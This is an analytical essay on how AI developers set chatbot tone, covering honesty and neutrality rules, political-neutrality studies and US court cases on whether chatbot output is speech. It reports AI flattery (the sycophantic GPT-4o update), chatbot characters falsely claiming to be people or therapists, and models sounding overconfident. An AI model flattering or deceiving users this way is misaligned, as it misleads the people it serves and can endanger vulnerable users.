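In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to put things compassionately, but not to create a false impression through selective framing or statements that are only technically true. It also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to avoid flattery. On contested political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and be reticent about its own opinions, but to avoid false balance where the facts are clear.

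The distinction between compassionate emphasis and misleading selection is sensible but hard to apply, because whether an emphasis misleads depends on what the reader concludes from it. To check whether a model's answers mislead, a developer would have to study what readers believe after reading them, as well as whether each sentence is true.

### Reasons that companies state and reasons that others infer

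Companies give several reasons for adjusting tone, and observers suggest others. A single change can serve more than one of them.

| Reason | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Stated by OpenAI in many announcements |
| Accurate signalling of uncertainty | Stated in both companies' rules, but seldom as the reason for a product update |
| Care for distressed users | Stated by OpenAI |
| Satisfaction | Stated by OpenAI |
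| Retention | Inferred by outsiders |
| Acceptance across political lines | Partly stated, partly inferred |

Clarity is the least controversial reason. OpenAI has said it wants answers that are easier to read, put the important information first and contain less clutter. Product manager Aarush Selvan said the goal with GPT-6 was to make "learning complex topics easier". Clearer answers can help readers, although smooth writing may also make a wrong answer more believable. Wheatley suggests that the new format may also increase ChatGPT's appeal, but notes that Selvan did not say so directly.

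Of the reasons listed, only accurate signalling of uncertainty directly aims to help people decide which answers to believe. It is also the reason with the least evidence in the companies' product announcements. When OpenAI mentioned caveats in March 2026, it was reducing them. The company may test internally whether the model's wording matches its accuracy. But users can immediately rate how pleasant an answer was, while they may learn only much later, if ever, whether its confidence was justified. Ordinary feedback will therefore mostly reflect pleasantness unless a developer deliberately measures whether the model's confidence is justified.

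Care for distressed users became a more prominent reason for adjusting tone in 2025. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Mental health experts guided the October 2025 update, which trained GPT-5 Instant to calm conversations and direct people to crisis services. A supportive tone matters here for a reason other than believability, since someone in a crisis may stop reading a cold reply before reaching the phone number. The same tone would do harm if it made a delusion seem reasonable, so the revised Model Spec limits it.

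OpenAI is open about wanting users to be satisfied. It collects their ratings, compares their preferences between versions, and describes its aims with words like "enjoyable" and "fun". This is an ordinary commercial aim, and products that people enjoy are often useful too. In the GPT-4o episode, however, users who tried the update liked it even though it was less useful.

OpenAI may also adjust ChatGPT's tone to retain users. Android Authority suggested that the June 2026 update could help OpenAI keep its customers, but this was the reporter's inference. OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" when it tests new versions, and in June 2026 it began showing advertisements to some users in the UK, which gives it a reason to want frequent use. However, in March 2026 it had reduced teaser phrases that tempt people to continue a conversation, and its Model Spec discourages emotional reliance. The evidence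 shows that OpenAI has a motive to increase use and a way to measure it, but not that it chose a particular tone to keep people using ChatGPT.

In practice, retention and long-term satisfaction are hard to distinguish. A person may return every day because they received good advice, enjoyed the company or formed a habit, and a count of visits looks the same in all three cases.

Acceptance across political lines is partly a stated aim. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of deep disagreements. OpenAI asks its models to assume an objective point of view, and its February 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company's "license to operate" as a goal. OpenAI doesn't say that it adopted neutral wording to avoid offending either party, but a company that sells to the whole public, and to governments whose ruling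 party changes, has an evident interest in avoiding such offence.

A company that wants both sides to accept its AI's answers will usually choose the same wording as one that aims for honest even-handedness. Their choices differ when the evidence strongly favours a claim that one side dislikes. A company concerned only with acceptance would soften the claim, while one following Anthropic's rule against false balance would state it plainly and accept the complaints. Approval ratings from both sides can't show which a company has done, because a vague answer may satisfy everyone.

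## Is choosing a tone an editorial decision? The arguments

An *editorial decision* here means a choice among accurate ways of presenting something, based on a judgement of what readers should notice, feel or conclude. A newspaper editor makes one when deciding whether a story opens with the victims or the budget. A designer who darkens grey text that readers can't make out is solving a technical problem. Setting a chatbot's tone resembles both. A developer can justify tone with test results if it is a technical matter, but if it is editorial, users have good reason to ask who made the judgement and by what rule.

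### The technical view

Researchers can test some aspects of presentation against a measurable standard. They can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether readers understood a text. A developer who adjusts the wording until it passes such tests is arguably making a technical correction rather than an editorial decision.

Philosophers have defended a similar position on scientific advice. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgements, because how much evidence they need before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. *Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, lists several critics. Richard Jeffrey denied in 1956 that scientists have to accept or reject claims at all. Others hold that scientists can state the uncertainties in their claims. An adviser, or a chatbot, could then say "there is an 85% chance"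 and let the person who has to act decide what to risk.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI extends this approach to politics. Stray proposes that the neutral answer to a controversial question is the one that all sides approve of equally, at the highest level possible. Researchers could use surveys to find that answer, which would give neutrality what Stray calls an "empirical ground truth".

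Another argument is that much of a model's tone is unintentional. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In other work it cites, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which developers are unlikely to have intended.

Users can also change the tone. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) describes journalists who choose their own models, source material and prompts so that a general-purpose AI meets their editorial standards. On this view, journalists make the editorial decisions and the developer only supplies a tool.

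### The editorial view

Every answer has some tone. If a developer removes a chatbot's warmth, users will react to its coolness too. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, similarly argues that moderate views are a political position just as left-wing and right-wing views are, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. The point about moderates doesn't rule out neutral writing, because a writer can describe several positions without adopting the middle one. But the writer still has to decide which positions to describe and how much space to give each.

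People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to present them. For *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was building an AI interface to its articles. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write four answers in the styles of a plain factual assistant, a storytelling science writer, a friend talking to middle-school pupils, and a social media personality who uses emojis. Four senior editors agreed that the answers contained the right information in the right amount, but one said "the tone is off somehow". The editors didn't want the chatbot to address readers directly or guess what they were thinking. The encyclopedia's managers also cared about trustworthiness, but they were more willing to relax the formal style to reach younger and less educated readers.

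A single default also reaches a very large number of people. Suppose that *n* equally popular news sources each have a slant, and that these slants vary independently around zero with standard deviation *s*. The average slant across all of them then has a standard deviation of *s* ÷ √*n*, so 100 newspapers together typically have a tenth of the slant of one. With a single chatbot, nothing cancels out. More chatbots help only if they lean in different directions. If their slants have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation is

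*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*).

With an invented correlation of 0.5, even 100 chatbots would keep 71% of the slant of one.

This shows that the choice of default matters, but not that it is editorial. A chatbot that converted miles to kilometres wrongly would mislead just as many people, but fixing it would be purely technical.

### Two tests

Neither view fits every kind of presentation. Two questions help to sort them:

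- **The standard test:** Is there a standard of success that people with different values accept? If so, a developer can look for the setting that scores best.
- **The editor test:** Would competent editors who agree on the facts choose alike? If not, the facts leave the choice open.

| Setting | Is there an accepted standard? | Would editors choose alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Yes, once someone has chosen the audience | Mostly, for a given audience |
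| Strength of hedging | Yes, for matching accuracy | Roughly on strength, less on wording |
| Warmth | Only that it shouldn't add errors | Within one institution, perhaps |
| Order of considerations | Partly | On some points |
| Contested term | No | No |

The entries are judgements based on limited evidence. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of giving editors from many institutions the same facts and comparing their choices.

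### Reading level

Almost everyone agrees that readers should understand an answer, and researchers can test whether they do. The encyclopedia's editors agreed on several ways to help them, such as defining essential concepts, cutting unnecessary jargon and opening with a paragraph that summarises the answer.

But they also thought it acceptable to make readers "put in some work", whereas management gave more weight to accessibility. A comprehension test can't settle that disagreement until someone decides what to count. Suppose a detailed answer makes ten points and 60% of readers understand it, while a simple answer makes six points and 90% understand it. The detailed answer conveys more points per reader (6.0 against 5.4), but the simple one leaves fewer readers with nothing. Choosing a reading level is therefore a technical matter only after someone has made the editorial decision of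 which audience and goal to serve.

### Strength of hedging

Hedging seems to be the best case for the technical view, because wording that matches a model's accuracy helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to say when a chatbot should drop the hedge. If acting on a right answer brings a benefit *b* and acting on a wrong one does harm *c*, acting is worthwhile on average when the chance that the answer is right exceeds

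*c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If acting on a wrong answer would do as much harm as acting on a right one would do good, the threshold for acting is 50% confidence. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. A chatbot that is 85% sure should sound confident enough for users to act on its answer in the first case but not in the second, so a developer who sets one threshold for everyone is making a judgement about users' risks.

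Stating "85%" would avoid this, as Rudner's critics suggest. But Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers still have to make value judgements for practical reasons. For example, an adviser limited to a short list of phrases must sometimes round up or down, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

Phrases that express about the same probability can leave different impressions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells its authors to call an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33%. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with more positive phrases in eight experiments with 4,150 people. The table shows the results of one experiment with 481 UK residents.

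| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability people understood | 24% | 19% |
| Completed the sentence with a reason why it wouldn't happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |

The technical view partly answers this. Whether scientists disagree is a matter of fact, so most people would agree that a phrase is worse if it makes readers see disagreement where there is none. Juanchich and colleagues recommend the positive phrases for this reason. But a flood with a 20% chance might happen and probably won't, and drawing attention to one of these facts is no more accurate than drawing attention to the other.

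*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) found that positive phrases encouraged more cautious decisions than negative ones in a role-playing experiment about floods. Whether more caution is desirable depends on the cost of preparing for a flood that doesn't come.

The two tests give different results for hedging. There is an accepted standard for how much doubt to express, but editors who agree that an event has a 20% chance of happening could still describe that chance in different words.

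### Warmth

There is no generally accepted standard for how warm an answer should be. Some people want encouragement and others want the answer in one line, and neither preference rests on a factual mistake. A developer can measure whether training for warmth makes a model less accurate. Nearly everyone would count a loss of accuracy as a failure, but many levels of warmth could avoid it.

The editor test seems to give the opposite result here, because the encyclopedia's editors agreed on a "neutral and measured tone". They ruled out emotional judgements, figurative language and direct address. Enni and colleagues then changed the interface from a conversational style to an impersonal one.

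The choice can still be editorial rather than technical even though the editors agreed. They worked for the same institution, and the workshop asked them to discuss their differences until they had a common list. They also saw the style as part of what an encyclopedia is. Editors at a children's magazine might agree just as firmly on the opposite style, and OpenAI has asked for a warm default style. The editor test is informative only if the editors come from different institutions and choose independently, since otherwise it may just detect a shared house style.

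### Order of considerations

The encyclopedia's editors agreed that an answer should begin with its conclusion. When one user asked about train departures, the prototype described the geography and history of the stations before saying that it was the wrong tool for the question. Most editors anywhere would probably put that warning first.

The group made a more debatable choice about an answer on a form of neurodivergence. Everything in the answer was true, but one editor thought it left out context that readers needed to avoid a negative bias, and the group agreed that worsening such a bias would be a serious problem. Adding that context may well be right, but it is an editorial decision because its purpose is to affect what readers conclude.

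In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such judgements with a measurement for political questions. They chose 20 divisive US policy issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

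The researchers then picked the most neutral answer in two steps. They first discarded any answer if another one had higher approval from one side without having lower approval from the other. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*. The researchers then chose the answer on it with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

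| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer was the most neutral by this measure on 60% of the issues. Its approval was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals than approval of GPT's default answer. Approval of Grok's default answer was just as even between the two groups but lower in both, which is why the researchers looked for high approval as well as equal approval.

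This is the best evidence that people with opposing values can accept the same presentation, though approval was moderate. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to the midpoint than to "agree". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Some people rejected balance itself. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

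### A contested term

Choosing a single word can mean taking a side, as in Stray's example of whether to call the war in Gaza a genocide. Of three answers from a small Llama model, one was that it was not, one was that it may be, and one was a list of arguments for and against. Stray suggests that the list is probably the right default, because people on both sides could find their view in it. Stray also warns that on such a divisive question, even the best answer might win the approval of only 20% of each side.

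The answer that Stray favours also contains the false claim that "genocide" is not a standard term in international law, although the 1948 Genocide Convention defines it. Stray expects people who value accuracy to reject answers with errors like this, but they can do so only if they notice the errors. A balanced layout might make this one harder to spot.

Listing both views avoids choosing the word, but someone still has to decide which disputes to treat this way. Stray concludes that an AI should perhaps give the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believes the earth is flat. Many editors would disagree. Stray agrees that constant hedging would be tiresome for most questions about the shape of the earth.

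### Neutral wording as a written rule

Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy shows that neutral wording can be an editorial rule. Under the policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, and they should prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent opposing views are. The rules are clear, but editors still argue about how to apply them. Over three years, the article on clean coal technology contained 39 distinct facts, which editors rewrote in 142 different ways.

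In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply the policy. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium a mix of sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased and the editors' neutral versions. The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and prompt reached about 64%. Including the policy in the prompt made no significant difference.

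The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples to follow, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labeled them neutral. GPT-4 flagged a sentence that reported an advertisement calling Barack Obama a hypocrite, although the sentence didn't endorse the insult.

The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that human editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it did. On average, it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four. Yet when 147 online workers compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they judged GPT-4's more neutral about 70% of the time. GPT-4 also tidied up grammar and style, which may explain part of that preference.

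In one case, a Wikipedia editor revised a sentence about the conditions a herbal medicine clinic "can treat", changing the phrase to "treats". GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. All three edits were meant to follow the same policy, but they would give readers different ideas about whether the treatment works.

The experiment is weaker evidence about current models, because the three it tested are old. It also compared each rewrite with a single human version, which another experienced editor might have disagreed with. But it shows that a written rule doesn't guarantee agreement, and that two reasonable measures of neutrality can conflict. GPT-4 was better at producing text that readers found neutral than at editing as Wikipedia's editors do.

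### Does intent matter?

Supporters of the technical view are right that a tone is not an editorial decision at first if nobody chose it. An editorial decision requires a judgement, and nobody decided that models should explain less to anxious users.

Keeping a tone becomes a choice once a developer knows about its effect on users, just as a newspaper editor makes a choice by printing a reporter's copy after noticing its slant. OpenAI made such a choice when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' concerns.

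Developers can also be responsible for effects they never intended. A drug company has to look for side effects and warn people about them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to test how its default tone affects users, whether or not choosing that tone counts as an editorial decision.

### Can users take over the decision?

User settings transfer some of the responsibility. Someone who asks for blunt answers has little reason to complain that they are blunt.

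But the journalists in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* are unusual users. They have professional standards to compare the AI's answers with, which a person asking about a rash usually doesn't. Even so, one journalist said that working with AI is "not something natural" and takes practice. People also can't correct a slant they don't notice, and some raters in the news-app experiment by Chopra and colleagues missed the political slants.

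Okoso and colleagues suggest that an AI should let users see why it uses a particular tone and switch back to a neutral one. Some of their participants worried that tone could be used to manipulate them, and 31 said that an inappropriate tone could damage the AI's credibility. Both suggestions would help users who are already suspicious. But someone would still have to write the neutral version, and the encyclopedia's editors and managers might not have agreed on how it should sound.

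A default also has to cover questions that neither the user nor the developer expected. Stray points out that no designer can work out the right position on every issue in every country, and concludes that "the defaults must be right". In one of Stray's examples, models have given different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. A user who asks in only one of those languages has no reason to look for a setting.

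### Choosing what to measure

A measurable target can still be a bad one. A developer could train a chatbot to have no effect on how people vote, and could measure its success precisely. Stray explains that this would be a mistake because the chatbot would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

Equal approval is a better target, but it also depends on choices. Stray and colleagues used only issues that depend on values, chose the survey question that defined the sides, and gave both sides equal weight regardless of their size. They acknowledge that some people might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. Stray says the hardest part of the method may be deciding which groups count. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, instead uses AI judges to apply editorial standards that experts wrote for different kinds of question,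 on the grounds that neutrality has no single numerical definition.

A rule that keeps values out of an answer may itself rest on values. John (2015) argues that moral and political values should play no role when scientists communicate with the public. A chatbot's mass audience seems to strengthen that case, because its users disagree about which errors are worst. But John's reasons for the rule are not purely about evidence and truth.

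Whether a design choice is editorial depends on how widely people accept its goal. Engineers choose a goal when they decide how much weight a bridge should carry, but nobody calls that an editorial decision. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that sounds more confident when it is wrong, so reducing that tendency is mostly a technical problem. People disagree much more about whether a chatbot should comfort them or how much space an unpopular view deserves, so those choices are more editorial.

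### Approximating political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude that full political neutrality is unattainable, for both practical and philosophical reasons. Training data and human raters introduce biases, often unintentionally. A model's answers also vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer. But neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they propose eight ways to approximate it.

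| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **For a single answer** | | |
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts instead | The user may be confused, or take a fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | The bias can still influence people |
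| **For a whole system** | | |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and topics alike | It can't adapt to individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
| **Across all systems** | | |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users may get contradictory answers |

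Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites, so two developers could both aim for neutrality and build very different chatbots. Diversity would also require systems that lean in different directions. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, four of the five default models were more popular with liberals.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the four single-answer techniques several models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. These models are now outdated, and the comparison is rough because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human checkers only about 75% of the time.

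To score the models, the researchers had to decide which technique suited each kind of question. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions but a direct answer on statements from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the human rights questions, which they counted as too cautious. Many editors would agree, but some of the rights, such as free elementary education or protection against unemployment, have costs and limits that people still argue about.

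## How courts and governments classify these choices

In the United States, the legal treatment of a chatbot's tone may depend on whether a court sees it as an editorial choice or a product feature. The First Amendment protects speech, including editors' choices about what to publish, from government restriction. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the restriction goes no further than necessary. Ordinary product-safety rules don't have to pass that test.

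The label also matters to people who sue. Under *strict product liability*, a company can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail, according to the American Enterprise Institute article *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. The main exception it gives is output that meets the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

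| | If tone is protected speech | If tone is product design |
|---|---|---|
| A law against a certain tone | Probably has to pass strict scrutiny | May count as an ordinary safety rule |
| A lawsuit by an injured user | Probably fails unless an exception applies | Can go ahead, but the user must still prove a defect and show that it caused the harm |

The two labels can apply to different parts of the same app. Even for speech, a company can still face claims for defamation or fraud.

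### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could filter, rank and label users' posts. A majority said that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it compiles other people's posts into a feed, and that a state can't override those choices to get a mix of views it prefers.

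The decision has less force than this suggests. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) acknowledges that the Court didn't strictly need that explanation to reach its decision. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly examined whether the laws were unconstitutional in most of their uses. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that the Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

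In a footnote quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority also left open how to treat feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Such feeds show people whatever they seem to want, without applying any separate content standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related question about AI in a separate opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what is hateful. In that case, it is unclear whether any person has chosen to exclude a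 point of view.

### How a developer arrived at a tone

*Moody* was about posts written by other people, so it doesn't decide how courts should treat text that a chatbot writes. If a court did extend the decision to chatbots, the way a developer arrived at a tone could matter. Imagine two companies whose chatbots both begin answers with "Great question!":

- Company A has a written rule that the chatbot should encourage curiosity. It trains the model to follow the rule and checks that it does.
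- Company B has no view on praise. It rewards the model for answers that get a thumbs-up, and the model learns that praise works.

Company A could say that it applies its own standards, as Facebook does. Company B's method looks more like the feeds that the majority did not rule on. Real developers mix the two approaches. OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should talk to users, but it also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic.

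Illinois draws a similar distinction in its lawsuit against TikTok. According to *JOLT Digest*, a Harvard law publication, the state argues that TikTok's recommendations aren't expressive because the algorithm is designed only to maximise engagement, whatever the subject. *JOLT Digest* agrees that the First Amendment shouldn't block the suit. An AI company could reply that rewarding answers that users approve of is itself a judgement about what makes a good answer, though a company could say the same of almost any commercial goal.

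This distinction would give companies a reason to write down their standards for tone, because a written standard helps show that a person chose the tone. The document could also help a plaintiff show that the company knew what tone it was creating.

### The case for protection

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes two arguments that the First Amendment protects AI output.

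Barthold argues that an AI company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets objectives for the model's behaviour and builds guardrails. Barthold considers these choices as expressive as a newspaper editor's, and cites as evidence the images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings that Google's Gemini produced in early 2024. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system.

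The episode shows that Google could control the output and that the public held it responsible. It is weaker evidence that the images were Google's speech, because people also blame a carmaker for bad brakes and expect it to fix them, even though brakes are not speech.

Barthold also argues that a person need not choose each output, as long as someone made a choice somewhere along the way and the result is expressive. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade even though they let in almost every group without editing its message. The First Amendment also protects Jackson Pollock's paintings, although he didn't know where every drop of paint would land.

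Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the opposing view that a developer gives a chatbot rough parameters and then "it's on its own". Research on tone partly supports both positions. Developers can reliably make a model warmer, which looks like control, but in the Oxford study by Ibrahim and colleagues, training for warmth also produced unintended errors.

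Barthold also argues from two cases that people have a right to receive information from a chatbot, whether or not anyone counts as its speaker. In *Lamont* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that made people confirm in writing that they wanted foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In *Smith* (1959), it refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the content of every book in the shop, because the bookseller would then stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar argument in a court brief and warned that without protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

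The argument from readers' rights is harder to answer because it applies even if nobody chose the words. Whether it protects a particular tone is less clear, because a law against flattery would leave users with the same facts in plainer wording. But the Court has also protected foul language, so a government couldn't assume that a rule about tone is constitutional just because it doesn't restrict facts.

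Barthold expects regulators to argue that a chatbot is a product, and replies that a book is one too. On this view, the state could regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity or energy use, but not what it says. Barthold also objects to bills that would give AI companies a "duty of care" towards users, arguing that this would in practice be a duty to censor. The objection is a good one against treating an idea as a defect, but it offers less protection to a company that leaves out an age check. Courts have to decide whether tone is closer to an idea or to a missing age check.

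### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on that question came in May 2025. A Florida mother had sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies asked federal judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she found that it had compared the app with video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. Drawing on Justice Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She did not rule that chatbot output isn't speech, although people often describe the decision that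 way.

Supporters of First Amendment protection for chatbot output criticised the decision. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objected that the decision relied on one justice's speculation, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, called its First Amendment analysis cursory. *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025), from the law firm Davis+Gilbert, contrasted the decision with a Georgia state court's ruling that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

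Conway's treatment of the app as a product is more relevant to tone. Courts generally don't count ideas, information or words as products, but some have distinguished an app from the ideas it conveys. A Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver. Conway likewise held that Character Technologies' app was a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it.

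The mother's complaints about the app's design included these:

- It didn't confirm users' ages.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems.
- Users couldn't exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed the characters to use human mannerisms.

Age checks, reporting tools and filters are easy to call design because they are separate from the conversation. Human mannerisms consist largely of words, so a company could just as plausibly call them expression as design. Conway didn't explain why mannerisms belonged with the other three.

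Conway also allowed a claim of deceptive trade practices. According to the complaint, characters insisted they were real people, and some presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Conway found that the mother had properly alleged harm from the defendants' "anthropomorphic design decisions". This comes close to treating a humanlike manner as grounds for liability.

But at this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the characters' manner had deceived the boy or contributed to his death. The question never went to trial because the companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). The ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges can follow or ignore.

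### When a confident answer is wrong

An older case about a book shows why tone is difficult. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tyler Tone, 2026) describes two people who, in 1988, picked and ate wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and failing to check the book's accuracy, but a federal appeals court ruled against them.

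Suppose that a chatbot makes the same mistake. The user could complain about several things, and existing cases suggest different results for each.

| Complaint | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It identified a deadly mushroom as edible | The mushroom book | A product claim probably fails |
| It sounded certain when the model's own confidence was low | None | Unclear |
| It said it was a trained mushroom expert | The supposed therapists in *Garcia* | A deception claim may go ahead |
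| The app had no way to report dangerous answers | The missing reporting tool in *Garcia* | A design claim may go ahead |

The complaint about certainty is the hardest to classify. A developer could defend confident wording as a writing style, like the encyclopedia's. A user could reply that the company left out a warning it was able to give. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a language model's internal probabilities can provide an automatic estimate of how likely each sentence is to be right, which the encyclopedia's publisher didn't have. The user's argument would be stronger if the company had measured the problem and chosen confident wording anyway.

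### Cases since *Garcia*

By late 2026, companies and plaintiffs were still arguing over whether chatbot output counts as speech. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a man who used Gemini, the plaintiffs told a federal judge that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all" and that Google's deliberate design choices don't turn them into speech (summarised in MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). Barthold takes nearly the opposite position, that design choices are what make the output expressive.

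OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, let alone a defective one. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. These suits are mainly about the information ChatGPT gave, so judges might say little about its tone or presentation.

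Some rulings in AI cases don't address how to classify these choices. In April 2026, a judge let another wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue, but the issue was whether to wait for related cases in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over the content of its AI's answers, which allegedly included false accusations. The opinion published by Delaware Courts lists the statements. In July 2026, the judge let the case proceed. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says the chatbot told him so. The judge called this theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the two sides had exchanged evidence, Claims Journal (2026) reported. A chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence, since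 models can invent such explanations. If Starbuck proved the claim, Google could more easily argue that the slant was an editorial choice, but a deliberate falsehood would also be easier to punish.

Courts have gone further in separating design from speech in social media cases. One court refused to overturn a verdict against Meta, saying that *Moody* didn't address liability for harm from a platform's design features as opposed to its content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes the ruling and notes that Meta expects to win on appeal.

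In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for children while TikTok, Meta and Google challenge them. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) concerns a law that California passed after findings linking social media to poor sleep, depression and self-harm among adolescents. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, announced that the judge had found the companies' addictive features "are not 1A [First Amendment] speech". That overstates what is settled, because a ruling on a preliminary injunction leaves the final decision for later.

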